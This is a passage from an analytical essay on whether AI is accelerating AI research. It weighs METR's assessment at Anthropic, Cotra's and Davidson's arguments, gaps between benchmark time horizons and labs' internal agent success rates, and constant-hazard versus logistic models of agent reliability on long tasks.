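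The factor of two is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR suggests the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's older models were better than their scores, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear when Anthropic's unreleased models are added.

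Outsiders can't check the rest of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses in its opening notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Mowshowitz takes this to mean the hidden case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

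Anthropic's safety policy includes an effects test. Its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Even with an agreed number, people can disagree about whether the threshold has been met. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks METR's findings show that it already has.

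### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up

Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast.

Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms, and researchers mostly work on the algorithms. Suppose each used to supply half the progress. If total progress doubles from 1 to 2 while compute still supplies 0.5, algorithms have to supply 1.5, three times as much as before. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds, they have to supply 2.5 times as much. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it.

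Better algorithms in turn require both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes a simple form of the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, in which the two matter equally:

research progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute grows no faster than before, doubling research progress takes a fourfold labour speed-up, and tripling it takes a ninefold one.

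In her last step, Cotra argues that researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more work. The human workforce is growing no faster than before, so AI has to do the extra work, and she guesses that this now requires about a tenfold speed-up. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers because large teams waste effort on coordination. Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

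That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because small changes in the starting figure change the result a lot. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates of overall progress. It assumes that compute and algorithms previously contributed equally and that AI caused all of the acceleration, and it leaves out diminishing returns.

| Overall progress | Algorithmic progress | Labour speed-up |
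|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

METR said it wouldn't be surprised by an overall figure near 1.3 or 3, so the labour speed-up could be anything from under 3 to 25. The estimate also depends on the equal weights. If labour had a weight of two-thirds instead of a half, tripling algorithmic progress would take only about five times the labour, and with a weight of one-third it would take 27 times. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, but her general point holds because researchers speed up more than overall progress in every row.

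### Will the acceleration feed itself?

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond people in nearly every field. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the claim that AI will soon automate AI research completely from the claim that progress will then keep accelerating by itself, even if developers get no more chips.

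Davidson thinks METR's findings strongly support the claim about automation, because AI is already better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. He is less sure that progress would keep accelerating by itself. For that to happen, more capable AI has to supply more research labour, the extra labour has to add to total research effort even though compute for experiments is limited, and the extra effort has to produce more capable AI. Each improvement also has to add enough effort to bring the next one sooner.

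The evidence is strongest for the start of the loop, since a moderate gain in capability seems to have added a lot of labour. The doubled pace is also evidence against the view of some economists that scarce compute would cancel out most of the benefit. But compute could still become a bottleneck later, particularly if some of the best algorithms only work, or only get discovered, at larger training scales. Davidson concludes that it "could go either way". Even without a self-sustaining acceleration, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster, and he doesn't think the world could handle that.

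### The trouble with waiting for effects

Judging AI by its effects, like judging it by the long tasks it can complete, ignores odd failures that don't change the outcome. Real effects are also hard to fake, because a developer can't train a model on next year's economic growth. METR's index of Anthropic's models lacks this advantage because it consists of benchmark scores.

But effects arrive late. Cotra's original standard implies growth of about 32% a year, and the world economy is nowhere near that. By the time statisticians could confirm such a boom, governments would have lost the years they had to prepare for it. Effects also depend on whether companies adopt AI, laws allow it and there are enough chips to run it. Two countries with access to the same model could see very different changes, and it would be odd to call the model AGI in only one of them.

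A transformation would also not prove that AGI had arrived. AI used for surveillance could change how every country is governed even if it could not do most office jobs.

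## Whether long benchmark tasks stand for real work

Developers can measure task length well before a model affects the economy, but task length is a good test for AGI only if an agent that completes 40-hour benchmark tasks can also do a week of somebody's actual job. METR itself warns against assuming that it can.

### Why METR's tasks are easier than jobs

METR gives three reasons why even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI can automate jobs. One is that the people METR times are new to the project and lack the context that insiders have. If insiders are 5 to 18 times as fast, as in the small comparison by Kwa and colleagues, a 40-hour benchmark task would take an insider about two to eight hours.

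METR's tasks also come from only a few fields. When METR estimated horizons in other fields, it found similar exponential growth but very different levels. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen, for example, were much shorter. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. But if a field's horizon is one-hundredth as long and also doubles every 3.6 months, that field is only about two years behind.

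The last reason is that METR's tasks are self-contained, clearly specified and gradable by a program, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in their suite. In a follow-up study, METR found that agents did substantially worse under holistic scoring, which considers whether the work as a whole is good enough to use, than under automatic scoring. Code can pass every test and still be so badly organised that nobody wants to maintain it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to a note showing that maintainers would not merge many of the code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a popular benchmark of real programming problems.

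The same *Progress Report* describes METR's randomised trials with experienced open-source developers. AI models from early 2025 slowed the developers down, although the best of those models could already do benchmark tasks of an hour or more. Later models seem to speed developers up, so the benefit in real work appears to have come after the benchmark results. METR can't say how large the speedup is, because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up. Others now run several agents at once, so the time spent on each task is no longer a good measure of the speedup.

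Training data may also make benchmark tasks easier than real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* identified 35 of the 46 families of HCAST tasks in METR's original study. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks. A model may have seen these in training, whereas a company's private problems are new to it. This could inflate scores, but Transformer's count doesn't show by how much.

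Studying METR's suite more closely may not show how well its results transfer to real work. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for features that make tasks easier for AI than their length suggests, but almost none had a significant effect. The post's author still believes that AI is unusually strong at some kinds of work, and suspects that METR's tasks are too similar to show the difference.

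### How agents do on the labs' own work

OpenAI has better evidence, because its researchers hand real work to agents every day. In November 2026, it reported that agents completed, without help, 46% of delegated research tasks estimated to take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success depended a lot on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

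An agent that completes slightly under half of tasks that take two to four hours has a 50% horizon of perhaps two and a half hours. METR's figure for recent models is about 40 hours, roughly 16 times as long.

The gap looks wider at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam (2026) found that benchmark results implied 80% horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Using the estimated frontier of September 1 instead of matched models, he got a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about nine. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than forecasters' extrapolations did.

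The horizons Naam uses are extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, rather than measured by METR. METR's November update allows a rough check. If the 50% horizon is 40 hours and the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, as it was for earlier models, the 80% horizon is about 7 to 10 hours. That is far below the extrapolated 26.7 hours and would reduce the 133-fold gap to between 33-fold and 50-fold. So the extrapolation probably exaggerates how fast the gap is growing, but Naam's 33-fold figure for matched models looks about right.

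Familiarity with the project could explain much of the remaining gap. If the estimates for OpenAI's tasks assume a researcher who knows the project, an outside contractor might need 5 to 18 times as long, so a three-hour task would take 15 to 54 hours. That difference is about the size of the gap at 50% success. The comparison is rough, since METR's ratio comes from only a few software issues. This explanation also doesn't help an employer, who needs the agent to replace an insider.

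One objection Naam lists in an addendum is that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to make an idea work that can't work, or to analyse data that nobody saved. Suppose 15% of tasks are like this. To reach 80% overall, the agent then has to succeed at 94% of the others. With the illustrative slope from earlier (β = 0.6), a model reaches 94% on tasks about 25 times shorter than its 50% horizon, compared with five times shorter for 80%. Impossible tasks would therefore account for a factor of five in Naam's comparison. If more than 20% were impossible, no agent or person could have an 80% horizon on this work. The obvious remedy is to have human researchers attempt a sample of the same tasks.

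Researchers also choose which work to delegate, which can bias the figures in either direction. If they keep the tasks that agents do badly, agents look more capable of the whole job than they are. But researchers also tend to delegate harder work as agents improve, which hides progress. In September OpenAI reported that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often.

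The rise from 23% to 46% is evidence against Naam's claim that real work is improving much more slowly. Assuming the same slope, it equals about 1.75 doublings of the horizon. If the 46% describes October, the horizon doubled every four months, close to METR's figure of 3.6 months. This calculation is crude because it uses only two numbers, and the mix of tasks may have changed. Still, the result is consistent with agents getting better at harder work while unclear or impossible requests keep the 80% horizon low.

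Naam's strongest point may be his complaint that Anthropic hasn't published comparable data. His addendum also raises the objection that Anthropic might be far ahead. METR measured faster progress at Anthropic, but outsiders can't check how often the company's agents finish the work that staff give them.

### Work that needs judgment

Reinforcement learning trains models by rewarding successful attempts. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction than to code or mathematics, because it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good. If agents learn mostly from work that a computer can check, a time horizon measured on that kind of work will overstate what they can do on other work.

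Kinniment and colleagues therefore added tasks that call for judgment to METR's November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

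None of the evaluation designs was useful, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The finding and the ratings are consistent if a design can clear the bar without being good enough for METR to adopt. On that reading, models went from plainly bad designs to nearly acceptable ones in a year. The result is neither a complete failure nor proof that AI can now design evaluations.

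The AI-designed evaluations were not compared with human ones. Human researchers also design many evaluations that nobody uses, and a fair test would have METR's staff score human and AI designs without knowing which were which. The task with philosophical arguments does have a human comparison, so its result is easier to interpret. METR has used similar material before, when it tested Opus 5.5 ahead of its release (METR, 2026). One of the five tasks in that test, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, was based on a dataset of arguments that had already been rated.

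METR saw weak judgment in other tests too. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. But on a separate open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. It also sometimes misread nuanced instructions. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

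METR (2026) included a task called Sunlight in its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, in which an agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report. METR (2026) later judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR was uncertain about this, and it based its view of the improvement partly on information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

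One reply is that people can supply the judgment. OpenAI's "research intern" works under human direction, and AI has apparently sped up research at Anthropic a great deal without being able to replace the researchers. This is a good reply about how useful the agents are, but agents that need people to supply the judgment are not AGI, since deciding what to work on is a large part of intellectual work.

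Another reply, that judgment is also improving and will soon catch up, may be right, but there is little evidence for it. Results on verifiable tasks show a trend over seven years, while results on the evaluation-design task show only a change from one rough category to another. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has welcomed METR's more creative tests, wasn't surprised that models fell short on them and said much more work was needed.

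### Reliability over a long task

Even if the benchmark tasks were perfectly realistic, few employers would accept an agent that fails half the time. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple way to work out longer or shorter horizons from the 50% figure. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, describes the idea as a constant hazard: in every minute of human work that a task contains, the agent has the same chance of failing. This is the continuous version of a fixed chance of an irreversible mistake at each step. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If h is the 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

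S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h, which is about a third of the 50% horizon, h. The same calculation gives a 99% horizon of about 0.0145h, or one sixty-ninth of h.

METR's logistic curve gives different answers. The table compares the two for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, using the illustrative slope of 0.6 for METR's curve.

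| | Constant hazard | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 12.9 hours | 8.1 hours |
| 90% horizon | 6.1 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 99% horizon | 35 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Chance of completing a 160-hour task | 6% | 23% |

Under either model, an employer who wants 99% reliability can trust a "one-week" agent with well under an hour of work, though the 99% figures are extrapolations far beyond what METR has measured. The models' predictions differ more for long tasks, where METR's curve predicts much better performance from the agent.

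The data don't fit a constant hazard very well. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but Ord's model predicts about three times shorter. According to Zhao, later analyses fitted Weibull curves, which allow the hazard to rise or fall. A shape value of 1 means a constant hazard, and a lower value means the hazard falls over time. One analysis found values of 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026 Ord revised his view and concluded that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

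Zhao shows that the curves can't support this conclusion, because they compare different tasks rather than following one task from beginning to end. If the conclusion were true, it would be encouraging for long projects. An agent that had worked for a day without failing would be less likely to fail in each hour of the second day, perhaps because it had understood the problem by then.

Suppose that, at every task length, half of the tasks are easy and half are difficult. The agent has a half-life of 80 hours on the easy tasks and five hours on the difficult ones, and the hazard is constant within each task. Its average success rate is then 58% on ten-hour tasks, 45% on 20-hour tasks and 39% on 30-hour tasks. The rate falls by 42 percentage points over the first ten hours and by only 13 over the next ten, because by ten hours the agent has already failed at most of the difficult tasks and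 its remaining successes are mostly on easy ones. The hazard therefore seems to fall sharply, although it is constant within each task. Ord had noted this possibility in a footnote to his original work. Zhao proves that a curve of METR's type with a slope like the one in the table could come from hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within each task.

Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate these explanations. If the hazard is constant, the chance that two independent runs both succeed at a task, S(t) × S(t), equals the chance that one run succeeds at a task twice as long. This is true of every task, so it is also true of the average, however much the tasks differ. The horizon for four successes in a row should therefore be four times shorter than the ordinary one, and even shorter if the hazard falls during a task. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which it was only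 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter.

Zhao's own analysis supports the same conclusion. For the five frontier models in the original task suite, the results from separate batches of runs are evidence against a constant or falling hazard. For TH1.1, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. All of this assumes that runs are independent and that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones, which can't be confirmed from METR's data.

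The same pattern would appear even if agents didn't get worse as they went along, provided human time were a poor guide to difficulty. An agent would then nearly always succeed at some three-hour tasks and nearly always fail at others, and METR's results for GPT-5 looked much like that. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* argues that human time probably isn't enough to explain difficulty, and suggests tracking other features of tasks, including the combined cost of the human and AI work needed to finish them.

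If failures are random slips, a company can run an agent several times and keep the best result, provided it can recognise a good one. If failures depend on the task, running the agent again won't help much, but the company can learn which kinds of work it handles and rely on it for those, even when its 99% horizon is only a few minutes. Zhao thinks finding out which is the case will take experiments that observe the same task at several lengths.
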